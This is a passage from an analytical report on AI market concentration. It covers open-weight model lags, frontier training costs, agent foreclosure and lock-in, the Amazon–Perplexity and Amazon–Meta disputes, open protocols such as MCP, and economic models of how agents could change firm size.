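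This is good for customers but weak evidence against monopoly. Both models in Roodman's example came from OpenAI. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, concludes that open models threaten the leading companies less than it seems, because those companies' own models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance. In addition, the 13-fold figure measures the cost of running a model, while a new competitor also faces the cost of training one.

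Lower running costs can strengthen the case for a single supplier. If the $1 task from the earlier example falls to 8 cents, one firm can do a billion tasks for $1.08 billion, while two firms splitting the same work would spend $2.08 billion. Adding the second firm now almost doubles the total cost, compared with a 50% increase before. This effect disappears if customers buy 13 times as many tasks in response, so it depends on how much demand grows.

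Open-weight models are more direct evidence of what followers can do. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best of them were an average of three months behind the best closed models on its combined index of capabilities. Its average for January to May 2026 was four months, so Goldstein and Salib's figure of six months, if anything, overstated the lag. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Users don't necessarily need a data center to run a capable open model either. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

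The lag is longer on some other tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for hacking and other cyber skills, and about seven months for understanding photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in cyber skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. This may be because developers tune open models to the public tests, in which case the most widely quoted lags are too short.

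A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability. In June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of intelligence, while the best closed model scored 60. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that a closed model had reached GLM-5.2's score 3.4 months earlier, but this does not show how long an open model will take to reach 60.

Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's combined share of business spending on models rose from 88% to 95% in a year, even though cheap alternatives were only months behind. Some of that money bought the companies' older or smaller models, but the figures still suggest that many businesses will pay a large premium for the best model, or for the reliability and service that come with it. One reason may be that even the best model isn't good enough for much of their work. *Our latest work*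 reports that when Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks in November, none met the standard it expects of an employee.

The cost of staying at the frontier has also grown far beyond Goldstein and Salib's $1 billion. Anthropic's compute bill was $433 million in 2023, according to Epoch AI, and now runs at close to $40 billion a year. If about half of that goes to research and training, as Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's compute in 2025, Anthropic has fixed costs of around $20 billion a year, or roughly 30% of the $65 billion in annualized revenue reported in the summer. Goldstein and Salib's figures for GPT-5 imply about 8%, but they count a single training run and leave out other research, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable.

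A market with costs like these can probably support a few frontier developers, but not dozens. The four developers that Korinek and Vipra ranked highest in November 2024, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, all still compete, though xAI now belongs to SpaceX. xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding, so a newcomer with enough money could enter the market. The evidence from 2026 fits a small group of expensive leaders and many cheap followers better than it fits a natural monopoly, though it doesn't rule out a later shakeout.

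### When being six months behind matters

For many tasks, a model six months behind the best one is good enough. If last spring's model can sort the Rotterdam importer's invoices without mistakes, a better one adds nothing. The importer can then choose on price, so suppliers with older models can compete.

A small lead in quality matters more when agents compete with each other, because the result depends on which one is better. In late 2024, Korinek and Vipra calculated from a public ranking that users would prefer the top model's answer to the second-best model's about 55% of the time. A person who wants an answer would hardly notice the difference. But if two companies' agents bid against each other for contracts and the better one wins 55 out of 100, its owner gets 22% more contracts than the other company. How often users prefer a model's answers is only a rough guide to how often its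 agents would win, but the same reasoning applies to trading, litigation and computer security.

The company that owns the better model may not gain this advantage itself. If it sells the model to everyone, the importer and the factory can both buy it, and neither gains an edge over the other. Both still have to pay, because whichever stopped would fall behind. Competition between customers could therefore keep the best models expensive even while older models cost almost nothing. The company would have more power if it could choose which side gets the model first.

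A lead could also grow if AI speeds up AI research. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the developer with the best internal models makes faster progress on the next ones. Suppose a leader and a follower each make one unit of progress a month, and the follower is six months behind. The leader's agents then become good enough to triple its pace, and the follower's agents do the same for the follower six months later. A year after the leader's pace triples, the follower is still six months behind, but the gap has grown from six units of progress to 18. If the follower's pace never triples, perhaps because it lacks the chips to run enough agents and experiments, it is 30 units and ten months behind at that point, and the lag keeps growing.

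Goldstein and Salib expect followers to keep up indefinitely, but a loop of this second kind would prove them wrong. Korinek and Vipra say that such a loop requires that further progress not become harder too quickly. Followers would also have to be unable to learn what the leader has discovered. Leading developers publish much less of their research than they did before ChatGPT, but Vipra and Korinek noted in 2023 that some open models had learned from closed ones by training on their outputs. Followers can learn this way only if they have access to the leader's best models, which the leader can reserve for its own staff.

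Public data show little sign of a runaway lead. OpenAI's researchers were handing large amounts of work to agents by the summer of 2026, yet the average lag of open-weight models grew by only about a month between Epoch AI's October 2025 and May 2026 estimates. But those estimates cover only released models and predate the November releases of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which now lead Epoch AI's index. A feedback loop could also start slowly, so a stable lag in May is only modest reassurance about the next few years.

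### Markets beyond the model

Goldstein and Salib limit their argument to general-purpose models, leaving out chips, cloud computing and electricity. They also set aside vertical integration, in which one company owns several layers of the supply chain, for clarity and because they think its effects are hard to predict. For example, when Google decided to make its own AI chips, it expanded into another layer but also gave Nvidia a new competitor. Goldstein and Salib accept that a company that gains market power elsewhere in the supply chain could capture much of the benefit that competition between models would otherwise pass on to customers.

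Goldstein and Salib think AI companies could be powerful even in a competitive market. In one scenario, set in 2045, four AI companies have automated about 6% of the world economy. Each takes in $10 trillion a year but keeps only 1% of it as profit, because competition holds prices close to cost. Goldstein and Salib describe these companies as "immensely powerful" despite having no monopoly power. Many businesses would depend on them daily.

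## How a firm that routes agents' work can exclude rivals and hold users

Customers can have little choice even in a market with several good models if one company decides which model, tool or seller gets each task. That company can practice foreclosure, which means shutting rivals out by denying or worsening their access to an input or to customers. *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*, a report by Bostoen and Krämer on the European Union's Digital Markets Act, describes two ways this could happen with agents. The owner of an operating system could favor its own pre-installed agent over rival agents. Or the company behind a popular agent could become a gatekeeper, a firm that sellers must go through to reach customers, and steer purchases to its own advantage.

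### Defaults and tied products

A default agent has an advantage because it is already on the phone or in the office software, and the user is signed in. The user has to find and install a competing agent, then give it access to email, calendar and payments. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) adds that large platform companies hold years of data about their users and can buy or obstruct smaller rivals.

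Tying strengthens a default. A company ties two products when it sells one only with the other, or makes them work together in a way outsiders can't match. Suppose the importer in Rotterdam keeps its supplier correspondence in an email service whose owner also makes an agent. If only that agent can search the whole archive, a competitor has to persuade the importer to switch both its agent and its email service at once.

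The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, examines in *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026) how large companies could come to dominate personal agents. Colville (2026) summarizes the report in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, writing that Google, Meta and Microsoft have each released a personal agent that draws on their dominance elsewhere, while Apple is still struggling with Siri. A chart of five companies sorts their products by whether they steer users to the company's own services and whether they share data or connections with its assistant. It lists 29 products for Google, including Android, Gmail, Maps and Flights, and 18 for Microsoft, including Windows, Word, Teams and LinkedIn. Some of these products may do neither, so the totals count the products each company could tie to its assistant, and it may have tied fewer.

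Figures collected in *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) suggest that such products help an assistant but don't guarantee its success. Google's Android runs on about 72% of the world's phones, and Google's Gemini app grew from 450 million to 750 million monthly users during 2025. But ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026 without an operating system to promote it. Microsoft had 450 million paid business seats for its office software but only 15 million, or about 3% as many, for its Copilot assistant.

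Early leads could still become permanent. The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2026) argues that regulators' choices will determine whether consumer AI "tips", or passes the point where one firm may take the whole market. In April 2026 the European Commission drafted measures to make Google open Android's features to rival assistants.

### Ranking sellers and charging them

The company behind an agent can also earn money from sellers. Suppose the importer pays a factory $15,000 for 5,000 cutting boards, the factory expects to make $2,250 on them, and the company charges the factory a 10% commission. The factory gives up $1,500, or two-thirds of its profit. It will probably pay if most of its buyers use that agent. If it raises all its prices to make up the loss, buyers who don't use an agent will pay part of the commission too.

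A percentage commission also gives the agent's owner an interest in high prices. The importer has told the app that it will pay up to $3 a board. If the agent agrees to $2.95 when it could have got $2.60, the importer pays $1,750 more and the agent's owner earns an extra $175.

Colville warns that a market controlled by one or a few companies could lead to excessive commissions, agents that favor partners and advertisers, and prices set for each buyer from the personal data that passes through an agent. Colville expects less abuse where users can easily change agents. An earlier report, the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, argues that people assume AI agents work for them like lawyers or estate agents, who owe legal duties to their clients, although the companies that control AI agents may profit from manipulating users or charging tolls.

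Biased ranking is hard to detect. Suppose an assistant chooses between its owner's travel-booking tool and a better one from a competitor, and a neutral rule would send the competitor 67 of every 100 requests. If the owner secretly triples the weight on its own tool, the competitor gets only 40. Each user sees one reasonable booking, so someone would have to compare many requests to detect the bias. In Besanson's model, a company favors its own tools more when they are more profitable, when users pay less attention and when outsiders find the routing harder to observe.

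### Selling a model to competitors

A model developer that makes its own apps could also hurt the many competitors that build on its model by giving them slower responses, lower usage limits or fewer features than its own apps get. But those competitors are paying customers.

Besanson models this trade-off with one provider that sells model access to other developers and competes with them for the same users. The provider sets the price and quality of access, the other developers decide whether to enter the market, and users then choose among the apps. A simplified example with invented numbers shows what matters. The provider earns $10 on each customer of a rival app and $40 on each customer of its own. The rival has 100 customers, and worse service drives away 50 of them:

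- If 30 of the 50 move to the provider's app, the provider gains 30 × $40 = $1,200 and loses 50 × $10 = $500, so it is $700 better off.
- If only 10 move to the provider's app, it gains $400 and loses $500, so it is $100 worse off.

The provider breaks even if it wins a quarter of the customers it drives away from the rival, because it earns a quarter as much from each of the rival's customers as from each of its own. The other customers may give up on such apps or choose one that runs on another developer's model. If the rival notices the poor service and moves its entire app to another model, the provider loses all $1,000 in access fees that the rival pays. Winning 20 customers, who bring in $800, would then leave the provider $200 worse off. It would have been $300 better off if the rival had stayed.

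Besanson's general condition for giving rivals worse service is

α × m × S × [(1 − S) + s] > p × ρ × η / q

The left side measures the profit from customers who change apps. There, α is the share of an app's quality that depends on the provider's service, m is the provider's profit per customer of its own app, S is that app's market share, and s is each rival's share. The right side measures the access fees the provider would lose. There, p is the access price, ρ is the probability that a rival enters the market, η is how strongly entry responds to service quality, and q is the quality that rivals get. A low access price therefore isn't always reassuring, because a provider that earns less from its rivals loses less by driving them away.

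The provider can also treat rivals well until they have built their products around its AI model, and then worsen its service. Besanson calls this two-period version of the economic model "open early, closed late". Suppose a rival makes $300,000 a year and could make the same with another AI model, but switching would cost $100,000. The provider can worsen its service until the rival's profit falls to just over $200,000, and the rival will still stay for that year. Rivals who foresee this may never enter the market.

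A provider may also keep its best model from most customers. Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to about a dozen partners in April 2026, which Besanson estimates left 95% of its paying customers without access. Ordinary competition doesn't remove this advantage as long as nobody else has an equally good model. But Besanson accepts that restricting a dangerous model may be better for society than releasing it, so the restriction alone isn't evidence of foreclosure.

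The argument is weaker where developers can switch AI models easily. Besanson's analysis assumes a single provider, so it leaves out competition between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Besanson acknowledges that software for routing requests among several AI models reduces the incentive to discriminate. The estimates for individual companies also deserve little weight. Besanson estimates that Google would have reason to create a gap in service quality of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, but with the paper's stated inputs for Google, its formula can't produce a gap above about 0.08, whatever Google's market share.

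Direct evidence is limited. Besanson found no public evidence as of April 2026 that Anthropic gave its own coding agent, Claude Code, better service than it gave competitors built on its models. Researchers could test this by comparing speed, features and how much text each product can handle. A complete cutoff is easier to detect than worse service. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) describes how Anthropic cut off the coding company Windsurf's access to Claude in mid-2025, after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. An Anthropic cofounder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company in that position. A supplier might understandably not want to help its main competitor, but Windsurf's customers still lost access to Claude through the product they had chosen.

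Acquisitions can create the same conflict. Ramzanali and Wheeler noted in May that the coding tool Cursor let users choose among many models, and warned that this could change if SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, bought it. SpaceX has since bought Cursor and renamed it Grok Build, as DevOps.com reported in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build* (2026).

### Amazon's fight with outside agents

Website owners can block agents too. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity to keep the shopping assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser out of customers' Amazon accounts. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor that threatened its advertising and add-on sales, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). In March 2026, a federal judge found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken computer-hacking laws and ordered it to stop.

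The Ninth Circuit appeals court threw out that order on August 4. Comet runs on the shopper's own computer. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to click (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026). The court reasoned that the assistant is a tool and that the shopper, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. It also said the ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). On September 10, the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

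The ruling gives agents limited protection. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says the court found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on its hacking claims, so the ruling isn't a final judgment. Rijo points out that it concerns agents that run on the shopper's own machine, and that Amazon can still set rules in its terms of service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon says that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicts what the company told the court. That could matter because the August ruling depended on which machines contact Amazon's.

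Amazon had begun blocking Meta's new agent, Muse, the evening before. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse, and that it cited concerns about security, privacy and transparency. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods.

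Meta could easily resolve some of Amazon's complaints by making Muse identify itself. But Amazon also claims a right to decide whether to take part at all, and it has a commercial reason to refuse, because it earns money by showing advertisements and add-on products to human shoppers (Goswami, 2026, *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*). Shopify, which provides software for online stores, let Muse in.

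TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI. By November, some retail sites accepted agents and others blocked them, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026). Sites also block agents for reasons other than excluding competitors. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) lists security concerns and cases where sites mistake agents for software that copies their content.

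A seller's right to refuse can also limit an agent owner's power. If Meta charged high commissions or ranked sellers unfairly, Amazon could leave and still reach its customers through its own site. This protection mostly helps sellers that are already powerful, because a small kitchenware factory couldn't do the same.

### What keeps users in place

Users who are free to leave may stay because switching providers is hard. The French competition authority has warned of this risk, according to PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk*. The authority cites data that put the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at over 84% of the global AI agent sector in May 2026. How hard it is to switch depends on what a user has built up with one provider.

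Stored memory is the most obvious example. Over a year, the importer's agent may learn which factories deliver late, which ones accept small orders and how large a deposit the owner will tolerate. Downloading the old messages would preserve the facts but might not include the summaries and preferences the agent uses.

Workflows are the instructions, tests and connections that make an agent reliable at a particular job. The importer may have learned to tell one model never to agree to a deposit without asking first. Another model might interpret the same instruction differently, so switching means testing the whole process again. A larger company also has to repeat its security checks.

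The importer also has to give the new agent the access the old one had, which may include email, a bank account and a dozen supplier accounts, and withdraw the old agent's access. Staff have learned which tasks the old agent gets right and where it tends to make mistakes, so they may supervise a new agent too much or too little at first.

A small saving may not justify the work of moving to a new agent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the move takes 60 hours at $50 an hour, and the new agent costs $100 a month less. The importer spends $3,000 and needs 30 months to recover it. If the old provider hands over its records in a form the new agent can use, and the move takes only 10 hours, the importer spends $500 and recovers it in five months.

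### What open standards change

Open standards make some of these moves easier. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common way to connect AI systems to tools and data. Without a standard, connecting five agents to twenty tools could take 100 connectors, whereas a shared standard has to be added only 25 times, once for each agent and tool. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different companies describe their abilities and pass tasks to each other.

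Payment standards instead address how a seller or bank can tell that a person authorized an agent's purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses digitally signed records of what the user allowed and what the agent is buying. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, lets a shopper buy inside an AI app while the seller remains responsible for the order.

Anthropic and Google no longer own the two connection standards. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects, in June 2025. That December, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up within the Linux Foundation. The payment standards began under the control of the companies that wrote them. A shared foundation makes it harder for one company to change a standard alone, but it doesn't require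 companies to let a competitor's agent connect.

*Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) favors open protocols but argues that MCP also needs platforms to guarantee two kinds of access. Read access lets an agent that the user has authorized see the user's data in services such as Gmail or Slack. Write access lets it act there, for example by sending an email or changing an appointment. A platform could support MCP and still give competitors only limited read or write access.

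The same limit applies to shopping. A payment standard could help an agent prove who sent it and avoid handling passwords. That would address some of Amazon's complaints about Muse, but Amazon could still refuse the order. These standards also don't transfer an agent's memory, retrain staff, change the default on a phone or reveal why an agent ranked one seller above another.

### The case for integration

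Integrating products can also benefit users. An agent that can already read a traveler's calendar and email can rebook a canceled flight without asking for the details. If something goes wrong, one company is responsible. Integration can also lower prices. When separate companies make the model and the app, each adds a markup without counting the sales the other loses as a result. A company that makes both has a reason to set a lower total price.

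*The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), argues that AI could change the kinds of intermediary that digital markets depend on. It accepts that established companies' control of platforms remains a concern. But ICLE also sees intense rivalry, in which new companies reach users by building their assistants into many platforms. If that continues, owning one popular operating system or office suite will matter less.

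Microsoft's behavior gives this argument some support. It could have reserved its office software for OpenAI's models, but by March 2026 it let customers choose Claude for several of Copilot's functions. Besanson attributes the change to competition and regulatory scrutiny. Microsoft had also agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason to open its software to Anthropic in particular.

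Agents could also make it easier to compare and switch providers. An importer's agent could read ten providers' terms, test each provider on last month's orders, transfer the records and rewrite the instructions. That might reduce 60 hours of staff work to an afternoon of checking. A new provider would have good reason to offer this service, but its agent would need the old provider's records, and the old provider could refuse it access, as Amazon refused Muse.

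## Do agents make the firms that use them larger?

Even a company that owns no chips, models or platforms could become powerful by directing more agents than anyone else. Whether such companies emerge depends on what limits the size of a firm. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist, when people could in principle buy each piece of work on the market. He answered that using the market has its own costs, because a buyer has to discover prices, negotiate terms and make sure the other side keeps to them. A firm takes on a piece of work when managing it inside costs less than arranging it with an outsider.

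Economists have also asked why one giant firm doesn't do everything. Hadfield and Koh note that many of their answers concern limits that seem peculiar to humans. People communicate slowly and know more than they can put into words. They also mostly dislike work, so employers have to supervise them. Agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers can at least try to train them not to shirk.

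In 1945, Friedrich Hayek made a related argument about entire economies. The economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had proposed that a planning board could set prices and production targets. Hayek replied that no board could gather the knowledge it would need, because much of it is held by people on the spot, such as a shipper who knows which ships leave half empty. He concluded that decisions had to stay with those people.

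### A headquarters and two managers

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI could remove Hayek's obstacle. Its model builds on Grossman and Hart's idea of ownership as residual control. The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a cafe. Either the headquarters owns both cafes or each manager owns one. All three then decide how much effort to put into things like learning what the neighborhood likes to eat, and no contract can specify that effort in advance. Afterwards they divide the proceeds according to what each adds.

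Two numbers determine which arrangement is better. The coordination gain, λ, is how many times more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafes together instead of one. Autonomy, α, is the fraction of that effort's value that a manager could achieve with one cafe and no headquarters.

The proceeds are divided using the Shapley value. Each party is paid the average of what it adds when it joins the business, taken over the six possible orders in which the three parties could join. A manager joins last in two of the orders and joins a lone headquarters in one. In the other three, the manager joins before the headquarters and works alone, because in the model the managers can't team up without it. A manager's reward for extra effort is therefore a third of what the effort adds to the whole chain, plus a sixth of what it adds when the manager works with only the headquarters,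 plus half of what it adds when the manager works alone. The share from the whole chain is the same whoever owns the cafes.

Suppose extra effort is worth $100 a week when a manager and the headquarters run one cafe, and α is 0.2, so the manager alone could make $20 from it. A manager who owns the cafe gets $100/6 + $20/2 = $26.67, leaving out the part that never changes. If the headquarters owns both cafes, the manager can do nothing alone, but the partnership now has two cafes to coordinate, so the reward is λ × $16.67. The two rewards are equal when λ is 1.6. In general, central ownership gives managers the stronger incentive when

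λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α

If managers can achieve nothing alone, any coordination gain is enough to make central ownership better. If α is 0.5, effort has to be worth at least two and a half times as much under joint direction. Central ownership also gives the headquarters more reason to invest, so it is certainly better above the threshold and may be better somewhat below it.

### Knowledge that can't be moved

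The result reverses if only the manager knows the neighborhood's tastes and a cafe is worthless without that knowledge. If one manager partners with a headquarters that owns both cafes while the other manager is absent, the second cafe is useless and there is nothing to coordinate. The manager's reward falls to $16.67 however large λ is, compared with $26.67 under local ownership. The headquarters has the same incentive either way, so local ownership is always better, as Hayek would have expected.

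AI could undo this reversal by turning the manager's knowledge into something the headquarters can own. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe software that digitizes records, learns skills from data on experts at work, and finds patterns that no person could. If a model can learn the neighborhood's tastes from sales data, the headquarters can own both that knowledge and the cafe, and the threshold returns to 1 + 3α.

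A headquarters also has limited attention. Suppose it owns N similar cafes but can process information about only K of them. Central ownership is then certain to be better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafes and α at 0.2, a headquarters that can handle 25 cafes needs a λ above 4.8. If AI lets it handle all 100, a λ above 1.2 is enough.

Both changes favor central ownership, but the model assumes that α stays fixed as AI improves, which seems doubtful. A chain's headquarters supplies bookkeeping, purchasing and advertising that an independent cafe owner might soon get from agents. If that raised α from 0.2 to 0.6, the threshold in the two-cafe case would rise from 1.6 to 2.8. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig consider knowledge flowing outward from headquarters and accept that it could make local ownership workable where it wasn't before, but they expect central ownership to prevail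 where coordination matters a great deal. They don't estimate λ or α for any real industry, so the model explains how AI could centralize ownership but not how likely that is.

### Evidence from cookies and supermarkets

Their early evidence comes mostly from older information technology. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough, which varieties to bake, when to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to its headquarters by satellite from 1987. By 1991 a system generated each store's orders automatically, and managers at headquarters decided what every store would stock.

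American retailing became much more concentrated over the same period. The four largest firms' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. Across industries, firms that invested heavily in information technology grew, though mainly in sales rather than staff.

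This pattern fits the theory, but it could have other explanations. For instance, private-equity owners were buying small companies to add to ones they already held. Such deals rose from 43% of all buyouts in 2002 to almost 72% in 2020, and cheap financing could have driven many of them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI. They also cite a more direct test, in which Anthropic let a model run a small shop and the shop failed to make a profit.

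Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also discuss several forces that favor decentralization. People are still better at some physical and social tasks and at rare cases with little data, such as an unusual medical scan. Signals take time to travel, so a drone in combat may have to act without waiting for instructions. Even contracts between machines leave gaps, so local agents may need the right to act when something unforeseen happens. Laws on mergers, privacy and professional licensing can keep decisions dispersed, and people may want a human judge or therapist. Local judgment is also valuable in turbulent times, which could include the transition to powerful AI. They expect such exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves. This prediction assumes that AI will keep getting better at the things it now does badly.

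### Firms that shrink, grow and shrink again

Hadfield and Koh suggest two further reasons for firms to grow. First, a company can use the data its agents generate as they work to improve every copy at once. Second, agents that carry skills from one field to another could let a company enter many industries. They cite a model in which the cost of maintaining varied capabilities falls gradually, but the economy shifts suddenly from many specialized firms to a few that operate almost everywhere. They add that large firms don't necessarily have market power.

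Koh developed the argument further with two colleagues at Google DeepMind. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, separate two abilities that people often lump together. Competence is how well a worker, human or AI, does a task. Coordination is how well workers function together as their number grows. In their introductory example, output per worker first rises with size, because a larger team can divide up the work, and then falls as workers spend more effort keeping track of each other. The size with the highest output per worker is

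best size = 1.75/(1 − coordination) − 1

The formula for the best firm size doesn't include competence, so a firm whose workers all become twice as competent produces twice as much at the same best size. The best size does depend strongly on coordination. It is 6 workers at an average coordination score of 0.75, about 17 at 0.9, and 174 at 0.99. At 1 or above there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker.

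As AI improves, firms can therefore shrink, then grow, then shrink again. Early agents are good at tasks but poor at working together, so a manager with a few agents can replace a larger team. If replacing people with agents lowers a firm's average coordination from 0.78 to 0.7, its best size falls from seven to about five. Later, agents' coordination passes 1, and a giant AI firm takes over any large enough market. After that, agents become so productive that the giant firm needs fewer of them to meet demand.

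Imas and colleagues measure a firm's size by its number of workers, including agents, so the last stage need not mean a return to small firms in terms of output or market share. A firm could shrink while its output rises and it still supplies the whole market. Market share would be the better measure for questions of power.

The giant firm in the middle stage is a natural monopoly in an industry that uses agents, not one that supplies them. Suppose a firm's output is proportional to the number of agents it uses raised to a power γ. If γ is 1.25, doubling output requires only 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times as many agents, so one firm can undercut two that split the market. If γ is below 1, many smaller firms can do the work more cheaply than one large firm.

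Current agents seem to be well below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite experiments by Ord that put γ between 0.48 and 0.68, which means that doubling a team of agents raises its output by about 40% to 60%. They point out that these figures understate the value of large teams, because they don't account for how much sooner a larger team finishes. In other studies they cite, teams of agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, depending on the system, often because agents lost information when handing over work.

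Early evidence from companies also fits the first stage. Startups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than other startups of the same age, and have flatter hierarchies. One experiment found that individuals with AI produced work as good as that of two-person teams without it. But another study found that established firms that adopted AI moved people out of routine jobs without cutting total employment. New firms may be starting smaller while established ones stay the same size. The founders of AI startups may also differ from other founders in ways that would have kept their companies small even without AI.

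Imas and colleagues stress that their results are scenarios, not forecasts, and that regulation, capacity shortages or competition between AI providers could prevent a giant firm. Two of their assumptions are especially relevant to ownership. The first is that firms can rent as many copies of the AI as they like at a fixed price, so no provider can raise the price or keep the best agents for itself. The second is that every firm only breaks even, because an outsider could offer to replace the whole industry on better terms. The giant firm therefore makes no monopoly profit, though it could still have great influence over the people who depend on it. The model does not determine whether the giant firm's owner would be an AI developer, an existing retailer or somebody new.

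### Cheaper contracts and smaller firms

Coase's argument also implies that agents could make firms smaller. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that agents could learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that others comply, all very cheaply. If using the market costs less, a firm has less reason to do things itself.

But agents may also make it cheaper to do work inside the firm. Suppose the importer in Rotterdam needs a packaging design. An employee can make it for $500, plus $50 of the owner's time. A freelancer charges $400, but finding, briefing and checking one costs $200, so the employee is $50 cheaper. If agents cut that $200 to $40, the freelancer becomes $110 cheaper than the employee. If the importer's own agents can then produce the design for $100, the work returns to the firm, but agents do it instead of the employee. Shahidi and colleagues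 expect significant shifts in what firms make and what they buy, but don't predict that firms will shrink overall.

*The Headless Firm* (2026) makes a stronger case for small firms. It adds that knowledge now goes out of date faster, so a company pays more to maintain a broad range of skills, and specialists that connect through shared standards would have an advantage. It allows for exceptions, including record systems that are costly to replace and investments useful to only one partner. *Going Headless?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to companies that sell complete AI products for fields such as law or accounting. Customers bought these products because combining the parts themselves was too much trouble. An agent can now do much of that work, so customers will pay mainly for the parts that remain hard to assemble.

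Independent firms could also use agents to get the coordination gain in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model without a common owner. By their count, a headquarters with 100 cafes needs 100 links, while the cafes would need 9,900 to deal with each other directly. That many links would overwhelm human managers, but agents might be able to handle them. The cafes could then pool their purchases and shift supplies among themselves while each manager kept ownership of their cafe.

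Firms may find it harder to contract out responsibility than work. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that an organization may have to explain and defend a result that someone else's agent produced. An accounting firm can buy a tax calculation cheaply from outside, for example, but it needs the evidence behind the figure if the tax office challenges it. Firms may therefore keep such work in-house, or keep enough staff and records to check it, even when buying it would cost less.

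These arguments for smaller firms are as theoretical as those for larger ones. They also concern the firms that use agents, and are little help in predicting concentration elsewhere. Thousands of small firms whose agents trade all day would need marketplaces, payment services and models, so the owners of those services could gain power even if the firms using them became smaller.

### Who spends most on agents

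Spending data show that businesses now use AI very unevenly. Kharazian reported in November 2026 that 1% of businesses on Ramp provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. The average business in that 1% therefore pays the two companies almost 400 times as much as the average business outside it. The median firm in the top 1% spends about $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $801 in the top 10% and $16.32 at the median firm overall.

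The heaviest spenders are mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. So the data support the narrow conclusion that, among Ramp's customers, a small group of similar companies buys most of the AI and probably uses much of it to write software.

The figures can't show that AI makes companies large. A five-person startup that spends $10,200 a month on AI per employee spends $51,000 in total but is still tiny. High spending per employee may even be a sign of a small firm that uses agents instead of hiring. Some of these companies may also build AI products for others, in which case the agents they pay for are doing their customers' work. Many of them run on investors' money, so their spending could fall quickly if that funding stopped.

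The sample also doesn't represent the economy, because it leaves out many of the largest companies. A bank or retailer with 200,000 employees could direct more agents than every startup on Ramp without appearing in the data.

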